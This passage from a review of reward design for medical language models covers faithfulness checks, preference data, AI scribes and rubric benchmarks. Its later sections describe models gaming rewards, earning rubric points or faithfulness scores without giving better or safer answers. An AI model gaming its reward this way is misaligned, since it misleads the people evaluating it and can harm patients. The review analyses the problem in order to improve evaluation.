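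Comparing scores across papers is risky. MAIRA-2, an earlier report-writing model, scored a RadGraph F1 of 12.9 out of 100 in Gundersen and colleagues' tests and 21.0 in Zhang and colleagues' tests, both on MIMIC-CXR. Gundersen and colleagues gave it one frontal image and removed comparisons from the reference reports, while Zhang and colleagues gave it several views and earlier studies. The gap between the two scores is larger than the gain reported for most training methods.

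Claims about hallucination tend to rest on weak evidence. Zhao and colleagues say HERO substantially reduces hallucinations, citing a faithfulness score of 0.773 compared with about 0.65 for strong baselines. The score checks whether each diagnosis agrees with the model's written reasoning and with the reference labels. It is also one of the nine components of HERO's reward, so the model was trained directly on the measure used to support the claim. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* reports fewer omissions and hallucinated findings, based on the research team's reading of generated reports, but gives no counts.

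Few of these studies include ratings by radiologists who compare the reports with the images, which would settle much of this. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), which uses CheXbert and RadGraph as rewards, includes an evaluation by clinicians who did not know which system had written each report, but describes it as limited in scale. Zhang and colleagues leave human evaluation to later work, and Chen, Jin and colleagues plan a reader study. Liu and colleagues give no radiologist ratings for UniRG-CXR, which Microsoft calls a research prototype that has not yet been validated for clinical use.

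## Faithful summaries of patient records

The rewards for radiology reports compare one report with another and never use the X-ray. A summary's source is text, so a program can check each statement in the summary against the record without a clinician's summary to compare it with. This check measures whether the summary is faithful to the record, which is different from whether it is true or complete.

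### Faithful, true and complete

A summary is faithful if every statement in it follows from the record, true if every statement is correct about the patient, and complete if it contains everything the reader needs to make a safe decision. Three hard cases from Mrs Novak's discharge instructions show why these distinctions matter.

Suppose Mrs Novak's record still lists amlodipine, a blood pressure drug that her family doctor stopped two years ago, because staff copied the old list at each admission. Instructions to keep taking it would be faithful to the record but wrong, and a reward for faithfulness would favour them over correct instructions saying that she no longer takes it. Training with that reward can't fix the error, so somebody has to ask her what she takes and correct the list. Notes drafted from recorded consultations can also match their source and still misreport the patient,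 for example when an interpreter makes a mistake. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, which used simulated visits, one vendor's product carried 11 of 20 interpreter errors into the clinical note and another's carried 12.

The second case is a reasonable inference. Mrs Novak's record never states what caused her pneumonia. Her doctors gave her an antibiotic, so a summary might call the pneumonia bacterial, but it could have been viral and the antibiotic a precaution. "Bacterial" does not follow from the record, so the summary is unfaithful even if a later test proves it right. Other inferences are safe, such as writing "you take a blood thinner" when the record lists warfarin. Where a study draws this line can greatly affect its results. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites research on visit notes in which counting reasonable clinical inferences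 as supported changed the rate of flagged errors nearly fourfold.

Finally, suppose the record advises against ibuprofen, but the model drops the "not" from "you should not take ibuprofen". This is a contradiction rather than an omission, because Mrs Novak receives a wrong instruction. The sentence is both unfaithful to the record and false. A program that only looks for medical terms in the summary that are missing from the record will not catch the error, since ibuprofen appears in both.

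### The annotated discharge instructions

Much of the research on faithful summaries uses data from *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, by Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024). They took notes from a Boston hospital and paired the Brief Hospital Course, in which doctors describe the stay for other clinicians, with the discharge instructions for the patient. Their labelling rules treat the hospital course as the only source of facts about the patient but allow general advice such as "take your medications as prescribed". Annotators mark each error as unsupported (with nine subtypes, including condition, medication and time), contradicted by the record, or medically incorrect.

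Two sixth-year medical students applied these rules to 100 instructions that doctors had written, and found 286 hallucinations, only 15 of which were contradictions. Most were probably not mistakes, because the doctors knew things from other parts of the record or from talking to the patient. But a model trained by SFT on these texts learns to add such details without a source, just as report-writing models learn to mention earlier films. The labelling took each student 30 hours. Working separately, they agreed on only about half of the errors, and each spent another six hours settling the disagreements.

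Hegselmann and colleagues then removed the hallucinations by hand and fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, an openly available model, on either the 100 original texts or the cleaned versions. In summaries of 20 other hospital stays, training on the cleaned texts reduced hallucinations from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary. The number of missing key facts hardly changed (3.77 and 3.73). GPT-4, prompted without examples, did better on both measures, with 0.45 hallucinations and 0.82 missing facts.

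On the same data, programs of the time detected these errors poorly. MedCat, a tool that recognises medical terms and links them to standard vocabularies, can flag any term in the summary that is missing from the source. On the generated summaries, only 3.4% of its flags matched a labelled hallucination, and it found 20.3% of the hallucinations. With the best GPT-4 prompt, these figures were 13.0% and 21.5%. Checkers have since improved a great deal. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark on which the best checker, given the patient's record, agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital-course summaries.

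### Where preference pairs come from

DPO needs pairs of summaries in which one is better, and the most direct way to get them is to have clinicians choose. *Aligning Language Models with Clinical Expertise* (2025) uses DPO for nursing notes about heart failure, and likens the preferred text to an attending physician's guidance to a trainee. Choosing is slow if the clinician checks both summaries against the record. In *Actionable Feedback* (2026), Jeong, Byun and colleagues had nurse practitioners judge which of two hospital summaries the notes supported better. Each comparison took about 20 minutes. At that rate, three opinions on each of 1,000 pairs would take 1,000 hours. Clinicians who work faster may choose the more fluent text and miss its errors.

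Clinicians' edits take much less work to collect, because clinicians already correct AI drafts before signing them. The draft can serve as the rejected text and the corrected version as the preferred one. But clinicians also add information the model could not have known. If Mrs Novak's doctor adds that her daughter will drive her to the clotting test, the edit improves this summary, but training on it teaches the model to invent similar details.

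Jeong and colleagues estimated how common this is from 30,000 visits documented with a commercial product. Several of them work at Abridge, which sells such software. A language model flagged unsupported additions in 57% of the edited notes. One researcher checked 20 notes and judged 80% of the flags correct, which gives an estimate of about 46%, though this is rough because the check was small.

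Since real edits are private, Jeong and colleagues tested the effect of training on simulated ones. They used 5,821 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, an older public collection. They had GPT-5.5 edit three small models' drafts to match what the clinicians had written, then trained the models on the edited texts with SFT. The new summaries covered more of the clinicians' content but were much less accurate. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5. When the researchers filtered the edits by reversing unsupported ones before training, most of the gain in coverage remained and accuracy largely held up. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten stays. In eight, they found the untrained model's summary better supported than that of the model trained on unfiltered edits. The model trained on filtered edits was as good as the untrained model or better in nine. The experiment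 used SFT, but DPO on the same pairs would also reward unsupported additions.

The absence of an edit doesn't reliably mean approval either. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in a pilot at the University of California, Davis, left 14.9% of drafts unchanged. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, so a model trained on edits would partly learn how much each physician likes to rewrite. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes using clinicians' overrides of AI recommendations as preference data, and records which clinician made each override.

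A third source is deliberate corruption, in which a program inserts or removes a fact in a good summary and uses the damaged copy as the rejected text. This takes little work and the location of the error is known, but it produces only errors the designers thought of, which may not resemble the model's own. Removing a fact is also difficult. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried to delete every trace of one fact from a visit note, and 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact remained in another form or the note no longer read naturally.

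The undamaged text can also contain errors. The same study checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. Notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Using these notes as preferred texts would teach a model to reproduce such errors.

### Detecting, revising and training on the result

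The remaining source of preference pairs is the model's own errors. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, published in May 2026, a model writes discharge instructions from the hospital course, and a detector marks suspect passages. The model then compares each marked passage with the hospital course and removes, corrects or keeps it. These steps repeat until the detector finds nothing more or the process reaches a fixed limit. The original summary becomes the rejected text, and the revision becomes the preferred text. After DPO on these pairs, the model writes its summary in a single pass without the detector.

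The study tried two detectors: MedCat, and a language model prompted with a list of error types, which the paper calls MedAlign. It tested the results on the hospital stays that Hegselmann and colleagues had set aside. Clinicians who did not know which system had written a summary labelled its hallucinations, two to each summary, and then settled their differences. They also rated quality from 1 to 5. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

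| Version | Hallucinations | Of these, contradictions | Consistency | Relevance | Coherence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 29 | 8 | 4.08 | 3.23 | 3.83 | 4.05 |
| SFT on doctors' instructions | 57 | 7 | 3.03 | 3.03 | 4.43 | 4.53 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 | 2 | 3.85 | 4.20 | 4.25 | 4.58 |
| Revision with MedCat | 25 | 1 | 4.08 | 4.13 | 4.55 | 4.58 |
| Revision with MedAlign | 22 | 5 | 4.13 | 3.95 | 4.48 | 4.53 |
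| DPO on MedCat pairs | 15 | 8 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.28 | 4.05 |

SFT made the text more fluent but nearly doubled the number of hallucinations, which is a bad combination for readers who can't check the record. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and unsupported medications from 1 to 8. DPO produced 48% fewer hallucinations than prompting alone.

The whole reduction came from unsupported statements, which fell from 21 to 7. Contradictions stayed at eight, more than half of the remaining errors. This may be because MedCat checks for terms that are missing from the source, and a contradiction such as "you have no penicillin allergy" contains only terms that are in the record. That can't be the full explanation, though, because revision with MedCat left only one contradiction. The preferred texts probably contained the right corrections, but the model didn't learn them through DPO. Chance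 may also have contributed, since the counts are small.

Surprisingly, MedCat helped even though about 97% of its flags were wrong in the earlier test. This is probably because the revision prompt instructs the model to keep flagged content that turns out to be accurate, so a false alarm does little harm, and a flag mainly serves to mark text for the model to recheck.

The 48% reduction in hallucinations rests on limited evidence. The benchmark covers 20 hospital stays, and the ratings are consistent with two clinicians scoring one summary per stay. That would mean hallucinations fell from about 1.5 to 0.75 per summary. The table also reports only the best DPO variant. For two smaller models, a single clinician counted the errors. DPO reduced them from 26 to 13 for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 15 to 13 for Gemma-3-4B. A clear strength of the evaluation is that clinicians counted the errors,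 rather than the detector used to train the model.

Combining detectors might make the pairs more reliable. Ye and colleagues, in the other May 2026 study, keep only the pairs on which two imperfect factuality measures agree. One measures how similar the summary and source are in meaning, and the other estimates whether the source implies the summary. The filter discarded 27% to 37% of pairs. Training on a single measure sometimes made Llama and DeepSeek models less factual, while using both improved every model. However, the data were not clinical and each summary was a single sentence, so the method still needs to be tested on patient records. Both measures can also make the same mistake, for instance if neither detects a missing "not".

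### Notes drafted from recorded consultations

AI scribes record a consultation and draft the note, which the clinician edits and signs. The drafts often follow the SOAP format: subjective (what the patient reports), objective (examination and test results), assessment and plan. Published training methods for these notes mostly use GRPO or a variant. LLaMA-Clinic instead uses DPO, with a note by Google's Gemini as the preferred text and the model's own note as the rejected one. This is inexpensive, but it trains the model to copy Gemini's habits, good or bad.

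Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, reward both faithfulness and completeness. GPT-4o lists the individual claims in the conversation and in each draft note, then compares the two lists. Claim precision, the share of the note's claims that the conversation supports, measures faithfulness. Claim recall, the share of the conversation's claims that the note contains, roughly measures completeness. The reward is the F1 score of precision and recall, so a very short note scores badly even if the conversation supports every claim in it.

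They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 800 conversations, sampling three notes for each. On the test conversations, precision rose from 0.844 to 0.899 and recall from 0.646 to 0.692. On ACI-Bench, a dataset not used in training, precision rose from 0.886 to 0.908 and recall from 0.652 to 0.697. The notes still left out about 30% of the claims, though many of those may not have belonged in a note. GPT-5 compared notes from before and after training and found fewer omissions in the later ones, especially in the subjective and plan sections, but showed no clear preference on factuality. No clinicians rated the notes.

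Later work varies the reward. *ASCRIBE* (2026), which writes Thai SOAP notes, uses five rewards, including separate ones for completeness and factual grounding. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026), an entry in a research competition, rewards the model for matching the medical concepts in a reference note. The model's scores rose after reinforcement learning, but some rise was to be expected because the reward was also the competition's official score.

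None of these papers shows how often such notes contain errors in a clinic. In the Davis pilot, physicians rated 356 drafts from their own visits. They found omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real details that the software had included or attributed wrongly in 9.3%. In 5.3% of drafts, they judged that an error could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Nine drafts had hallucinations that serious, and seven had omissions that serious. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, by contrast, major omissions were far more common than major hallucinations. Physicians who rate drafts of their own visits from memory may miss an omission because they have forgotten the same detail.

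Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes in 2026. A language model proposed possible errors in the 565 resulting notes. The same model and one from another company then each tried to refute every proposed error that seemed important. At least one error survived these checks in 31.3% of notes. The figure was 24.8% after excluding invented identities and dates, which a connected patient record might have supplied. Errors about allergies and medications formed the largest group. Two of the products recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone calls, presenting what the patient had described as if the doctor had observed it.

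These rates depend heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Fox and colleagues repeated part of the review with the same model and evidence, changing only the instruction. The model confirmed 9.3% of the proposed errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A single percentage from a vendor therefore means little without the rules used to count errors. Clinicians' own notes also contain errors. In a vendor's study that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits. In a Veterans Health Administration comparison, described in *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*, 11 AI scribes produced lower-quality notes than 18 human writers.

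### Becoming faithful by saying less

"You were in hospital with pneumonia" is a perfectly faithful summary of Mrs Novak's stay. It also leaves out the clotting test, her warfarin and her allergy. Since every extra statement is another chance of a hallucination, a reward for faithfulness alone encourages a model to write less. The studies differ in how well they rule this out:

| Study | Change in faithfulness | Evidence on omissions |
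|---|---|---|
| Hegselmann and colleagues | Hallucinations per summary fell from 2.60 to 1.55 | Counted directly: missing key facts went from 3.77 to 3.73 |
| *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization* | Total hallucinations fell from 29 to 15 | No count; relevance rating rose from 3.23 to 3.90 |
| Ye and colleagues | Factuality scores rose | No count; summaries dropped details |
| Jeong and colleagues, filtered edits | Largely unchanged | Coverage of clinicians' content generally rose |
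| Jhaveri and colleagues | Claim precision rose from 0.844 to 0.899 | Claim recall rose from 0.646 to 0.692 |

The objection clearly applies to Ye and colleagues' method. When they asked ChatGPT to compare overall quality, it usually chose the summaries from SFT, and its explanations cited their greater detail. Ye and colleagues describe their own summaries as more abstract and say that omitting some unnecessary details reduces the risk of inconsistency. Such details may be unnecessary in a summary of a news story, but in discharge instructions they could include the date of a blood test.

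In the detection-guided study, relevance ratings rose after DPO, which suggests that the model left out fewer key facts. The study followed Hegselmann and colleagues' method, in which annotators mark the key facts before they rate relevance. In their original study, a score of four meant one missing key fact and a score of two meant three. The revision prompt also included an instruction to add important information missing from the draft, so the preference pairs rewarded completeness as well as caution. One small concern is that relevance in the revision results fell from 4.20 without a detector to 4.13 with MedCat and 3.95 with MedAlign, and hallucinations fell in the same order.

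Jeong and colleagues give stronger evidence that summaries don't have to be short to be faithful. Training Qwen-2.5-7B on filtered edits lengthened its summaries from 109 words to 220, with little or no loss of accuracy.

Rewarding completeness directly would be the obvious remedy for omissions, and *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) argues for recall as the main measure of visit notes. But the judge that supplies the reward has to detect what is missing. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on pairs of notes that differed in a single error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time. When it was an omission, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Better wording and repeated votes did not solve the problem.

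It helped to have the judge list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. Jhaveri and colleagues compute recall the same way. One version of this check caught 24.6% of the notes that had omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. Another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both failed when the note repeated the missing fact under another heading. Even the second version missed nearly two thirds of the incomplete notes, so a model trained against it could still drop many facts without losing any reward.

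## Rewards from exam answers and physician rubrics

When Mrs Novak asks whether she can take ibuprofen for her sore chest, developers have no source document to check the model's answer against. They can instead base the reward on the final choice in an exam question, the reasoning behind a conclusion, or the quality of open-ended advice. The final choice is by far the easiest to check, but it is the weakest evidence of whether Mrs Novak would get safe advice.

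### Exam keys

Medical exams supply thousands of questions with official answers. One might read: "A 71-year-old woman takes warfarin. Which of these four drugs would most increase her risk of bleeding?" The policy writes its reasoning and picks an option, and a program compares that option with the official answer. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This check takes almost no compute and doesn't need a judge, which might make mistakes. HuatuoGPT-o1 is an early system of this general kind. Its developers trained it on medical problems that each have one checkable answer, much as others had done with mathematics.

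The reward depends only on which option the model chooses. A policy that guesses among four options is right a quarter of the time, so if it writes eight answers to a question, there is a 90% chance that at least one is right. GRPO then makes every token of the lucky answer more likely, including any bad reasoning. Over thousands of questions the luck averages out, and training favours reasoning that tends to lead to the right choice. But it also favours shortcuts, such as ruling out options that look odd, which don't work when a patient asks a question without answer options.

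The exam question also states that the woman takes warfarin. Mrs Novak may not think to mention it, so a safe answer has to include a question about what else she takes. A model could correctly pick ibuprofen in the exam and still tell her the usual dose.

Exam results turn out to be a poor guide to open advice. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *ConRub-Med*, tested several models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU. They also used HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult health conversations that a language model grades against physicians' criteria. All scores are out of 100:

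| Model | MedMCQA | MMLU, medical | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 63.0 | 74.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 57.5 | 78.4 | 6.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.8 | 91.3 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 90.5 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 80.6 | 89.7 | 37.7 |

The last three models are within five points of one another on both exams, but GPT-5 Mini scores more than three times as high as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the conversations. Part of that gap may come from the test itself, since OpenAI made HealthBench, GPT-5 Mini and the grading model. The table also can't show whether exam training made HuatuoGPT-o1's advice worse, because Zhu and colleagues did not test the model it started from.

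Rewarding good reasoning would help, but exam answer keys don't cover it. One compromise is to check all of the model's conclusions, not only its main answer. *InclusionMed* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 312 published hospital cases, and an answer counts only if the main diagnosis is right and the case supports every other diagnosis given. A reward could apply the same rule, so that a lucky guess accompanied by invented complications would earn nothing, but it still wouldn't assess the model's advice to the patient.

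### HealthBench and its formula

To grade open-ended advice, someone has to write down what a good answer contains. OpenAI did this on a large scale with HealthBench, published in May 2025. According to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025), 262 physicians practising in 60 countries helped to build it. Each of its 5,000 realistic conversations ends with a message that the model must answer and has its own rubric.

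TechRound reports 48,562 criteria in total, or just under ten per conversation. Each is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty. They cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication and instruction-following, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judges whether the answer meets each criterion.

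The score for one conversation is the points earned divided by the positive points available, a formula that Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, set out for the benchmark's successor:

$$s = \frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Penalties enter the numerator but not the denominator, so a harmful answer can score below zero. The benchmark averages the scores over all conversations and then clips the average to between 0 and 1. HuatuoGPT-o1 scored exactly zero, so its average before clipping was probably negative.

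Suppose a father writes that his four-year-old has had a temperature of 39 °C since last night and asks what to do. The model answers: "Give her small drinks often. Children's paracetamol or aspirin will bring the fever down. Check the packet for the right dose for her weight." The aspirin is dangerous, because in children it can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but severe illness of the liver and brain. An invented rubric might grade the answer like this:

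| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care, such as trouble breathing | +10 | No | 0 |
| Says that the dose depends on the child's weight | +7 | Yes | 7 |
| Advises frequent drinks | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Uses words a parent will understand | +3 | Yes | 3 |
| Recommends aspirin | −9 | Yes | −9 |

The positive points add up to 25 and the answer earns 6, so it scores 0.24. Without the aspirin it would score 0.60. But if the model keeps the aspirin and adds the warning signs, it earns 16 points and scores 0.64. The answer that recommends a dangerous drug then scores higher than the one that only omits the warning signs. Even a ten-point penalty for the aspirin would only make the two tie. Because the formula adds all the points together, enough good advice can offset a dangerous sentence.

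### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench has become less useful for comparing current models. Nie and colleagues ran eight models of quite different strength on it in 2026 and found that the scores had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points out of 100. They left HealthBench out of their index.

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a benchmark built from clinicians' own questions, in April 2026. It has 525 tasks selected from 15,079 conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that OpenAI made the benchmark difficult in two ways. About a third of the examples come from doctors deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would. GPT-5.4 grades the answers, and the score includes an adjustment for length.

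Physicians also wrote answers, with unlimited time and access to the web, and scored 43.7 out of 100. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for health professionals. Physicians can lose points without giving wrong advice. A doctor writing to a colleague may leave out things that the colleague already knows, or may disagree with the rubric's authors about what a good answer needs.

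By September 2026 the scores were somewhat higher. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 63.4 for that model and 60.5 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests of competitors' models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 58.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 52.1. Each figure is the model's best result at any effort setting.

OpenAI built both benchmarks, supplies the judge for both and tests its own models on them. This is a conflict of interest, though OpenAI has published the tasks so others can rerun them. Nie and colleagues reran HealthBench Professional, and GPT-6 Astra came first in all six named specialties among the ten models they analysed in detail. Its lead therefore doesn't depend on OpenAI running the test, although they kept OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge. On PhysicianBench, where models work through cases in a simulated patient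 record system, GPT-6 Astra completed 46 of 100 cases and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62. PhysicianBench measures a different skill, so this doesn't prove bias, but leading on OpenAI's benchmark doesn't mean leading in medicine generally.

Details of the test setup can also matter more than the choice of model. Cruz and Rey-Blanco, of the company TietAI, tested their own system, which runs on Google's Gemini models and scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also found that a common testing program passes on only the user's last message, although 22% of the tasks contain follow-up questions. With a GPT-5 judge, passing on the whole conversation raised their score from 52.2 to 58.5. Both effects are larger than the 2.9-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

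The overall score also hides large differences between skills. Nie and colleagues sorted the tasks by the main skill each requires and took the median score over their ten models. Patient communication was highest at 69.1, though that figure rests on at most 32 tasks. Safety and ethics scored 48.8 and medical calculation 47.0. Scores for safety and ethics varied most between models, from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra. When they sorted individual criteria instead of whole tasks, models did worst on gathering and clarifying information, which is what Mrs Novak's question requires.

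### Turning rubrics into rewards

Developers usually train on a rubric with GRPO. The judge marks each answer in a group on every criterion, and the answer's total becomes its reward. If a group contained both fever answers, the one with aspirin would get a lower reward than the one without it.

It is hard to get enough rubrics. HealthBench took its 262 physicians 11 months, according to *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026). The *Health-SCORE* team, at the company Optum AI, instead wrote a small set of criteria once to reuse across tasks. They took the physicians' criteria for one HealthBench theme, tasks that involve health data, and used a program to group those with similar meanings. Two experts checked 500 of the group assignments and agreed with 95% of them. This process produced 29 general criteria, such as not inventing clinical information, asking when information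 is missing and recognising life-threatening conditions.

For each question, a language model rates the relevance of all 29 criteria from 1 to 5 and keeps the relevant ones, about 11 on average. The judge gives +1 for each desirable criterion the answer meets, −1 for each undesirable one and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of these scores. The selected criteria also appear in the model's prompt during training.

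Yang and colleagues compared this with other reward designs on held-out conversations from the same theme, using the physicians' original rubrics for the final scoring. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Criteria used in the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| One general instruction to be helpful and follow the user's instructions | 0.278 |
| Criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote for each question | 0.321 |
| Health-SCORE, relevant criteria only | 0.345 |
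| Health-SCORE, all 29 criteria every time | 0.051 |

As the last row shows, applying every criterion to every question produced a much worse model than a one-line instruction did, so the selection step matters at least as much as the criteria. Yang and colleagues describe the selective version as competitive with training on the physicians' own rubrics, which they treat as the upper limit.

In one of their examples, a user describes a child with earache and a fever and asks for a note in SOAP format. Before this training, Qwen3-32B mentions a bulging eardrum that the user never reported, and its note scores −0.25. After training, the model writes a short note containing only the reported facts, which scores 0.82.

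All selected criteria carry equal weight, which makes the reward simple but, unlike HealthBench's scoring, doesn't give more weight to more important criteria. One of the 29 criteria covers suitable SOAP formatting and another covers recognising critical conditions. When both apply, a missing heading lowers the reward as much as a missed emergency.

ConRub-Med, which Zhu and colleagues developed at Tsinghua University and Ant Group, creates new criteria for each question without physicians. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30. A fourth model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, removes faulty criteria and groups those that make the same point. The method keeps only criteria that all three models proposed, up to ten per question, and adds two general ones on factual correctness and appropriateness. The set covers 5,166 questions.

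For each criterion, the judge marks the answer as correct (+1), missing (0) or wrong (−1), and the reward is the average, so an error lowers the reward more than an omission does. Suppose one answer gets two of three criteria right and makes a false claim about the third, while another gets one right and omits the other two. If the judge could only mark each criterion as met or not met, the first answer would score 2/3 and the second 1/3. With three marks, both score 1/3. This is an improvement, although the answer with the false claim could still be more dangerous.

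When all eight answers to a question earn the same reward, they give GRPO no training signal. ConRub-Med then has the judge compare the answers in four pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. A win counts only if the judge picks the same answer both times.

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small general model, and added these parts one at a time. PubMedQA asks questions about medical research papers, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions:

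| Version | HealthBench Hard | PubMedQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.30 | 76.40 | 87.25 |
| Criteria from GPT-5 Mini alone | 26.02 | 71.60 | 82.26 |
| Criteria on which three models agree | 32.71 | 64.80 | 45.29 |
| With separate marks for errors | 36.40 | 71.60 | 44.36 |
| With comparison of tied answers (ConRub-Med) | 38.98 | 71.80 | 74.68 |

Each step raised the HealthBench Hard score, and the largest gain came from using any rubric at all. The final score of 38.98 is slightly above the 37.74 of GPT-5 Mini, one of the models that wrote the criteria. It also exceeds the 37.30 of InfiMed-ORBIT, an earlier rubric method that used 28,000 training examples.

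The other two columns show that rubric training made the model worse at PubMedQA and at following instructions, and for a while much worse. Comparing tied answers seems to have restored most of the lost IFEval score, but it changed the update for only 90 of 15,456 groups. Thirty points is a surprisingly large effect for so few groups, and some of it could be chance because Zhu and colleagues trained each version only once. The gain on HealthBench Hard was also smaller for a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which rose from 9.46 to 33.17 and fell on three of the five other medical tests.

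A third approach replaces the live judge with a trained reward model. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints*, had language models write questions, rubrics and answers of varying quality, then trained a network to score each dimension of quality separately. With this reward, their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 62.7 on HealthBench and 44.7 on the Hard set. These scores aren't directly comparable with ConRub-Med's. Jin and colleagues report an 85% improvement on the Hard set, which implies a starting score of about 24, while Zhu and colleagues' Qwen model of the same size started at 9.46.

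### Testing the case for rubrics

Supporters argue that rubrics are readable and specific, and that they cost less than having experts grade every answer. The cost argument is the strongest. ConRub-Med's training run produced about 124,000 answers, each with roughly 11 criteria to check, for a total of about 1.4 million verdicts. An expert who spent one minute on each answer would need more than 2,000 hours. The automatic judge graded the answers during training, using four of the run's eight graphics processors.

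A rubric is easier to read than a learned reward model. A physician who thinks the aspirin penalty is too small can see the number and object to it. But a judge can still apply a clear criterion incorrectly. One ConRub-Med training question asked for a radiation dose rate, and a criterion required the value 2.14. One answer gave that value, and another gave 7,690 because of a unit error that multiplied the result by 3,600. The judge marked both answers correct on all seven criteria, and only the later comparison of tied answers caught the error.

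Specific criteria do seem to help, since Health-SCORE's selected criteria beat a general instruction. It is harder to establish whether they are the right criteria. Zhu and colleagues had two medical experts rate criteria for 17 questions without knowing which method had produced them. Both rated 99.3% of the ConRub-Med criteria as clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those from a single model. Nearly all the criteria from both sources were medically valid, so requiring agreement between models made them more relevant but not measurably more correct. It can also discard a good criterion that only one of three models produced, such as a rare but important warning.

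Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as a judge on 60,896 examples that physicians had also marked. Yang and colleagues report that it agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of the seven themes, and never ranked in the bottom third of physicians. This is good evidence that the judge is about as reliable as a typical physician, but not that its verdicts are correct. Even where two competent doctors would mark an answer differently, training uses a single score as if it were correct.

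Training may also teach a model to do well on this kind of test rather than to give better advice, and models can learn to collect points without improving their answers. Health-SCORE is more exposed to this problem than the other method because its criteria come from HealthBench. The held-out conversations were new to the model, but their rubrics may have helped to shape the reward. Experts checked 500 assignments, or 10% of the total, which implies about 5,000 criteria, roughly the number attached to all 477 conversations in the theme, including those in the test. However, Health-SCORE also beat the other automatic reward designs on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark with different questions and rubrics, which suggests that the model learned more than what HealthBench's rubrics reward.

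Zhu and colleagues checked their training data for questions copied from HealthBench Hard and found none. But their model was trained on the same kind of task as the test, medical questions graded by rubric. Its HealthBench Hard score rose sixfold, while its MedMCQA score rose by less than two points and its PubMedQA score fell. This could be because the model gives better advice, which the exams don't measure, or because its answers fit the grading format better. Physicians could tell which by reading the answers, but in both studies GPT-4.1 scored the trained models on HealthBench.

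## Higher rubric scores with worse medical answers

In 2026, three research teams had language models compare a model's whole medical answers from before and after ordinary rubric training, without seeing the rubric. The language models usually preferred the answers from before training. This kind of comparison is the closest substitute so far for having physicians read the answers.

### Two ways to gain points without better advice

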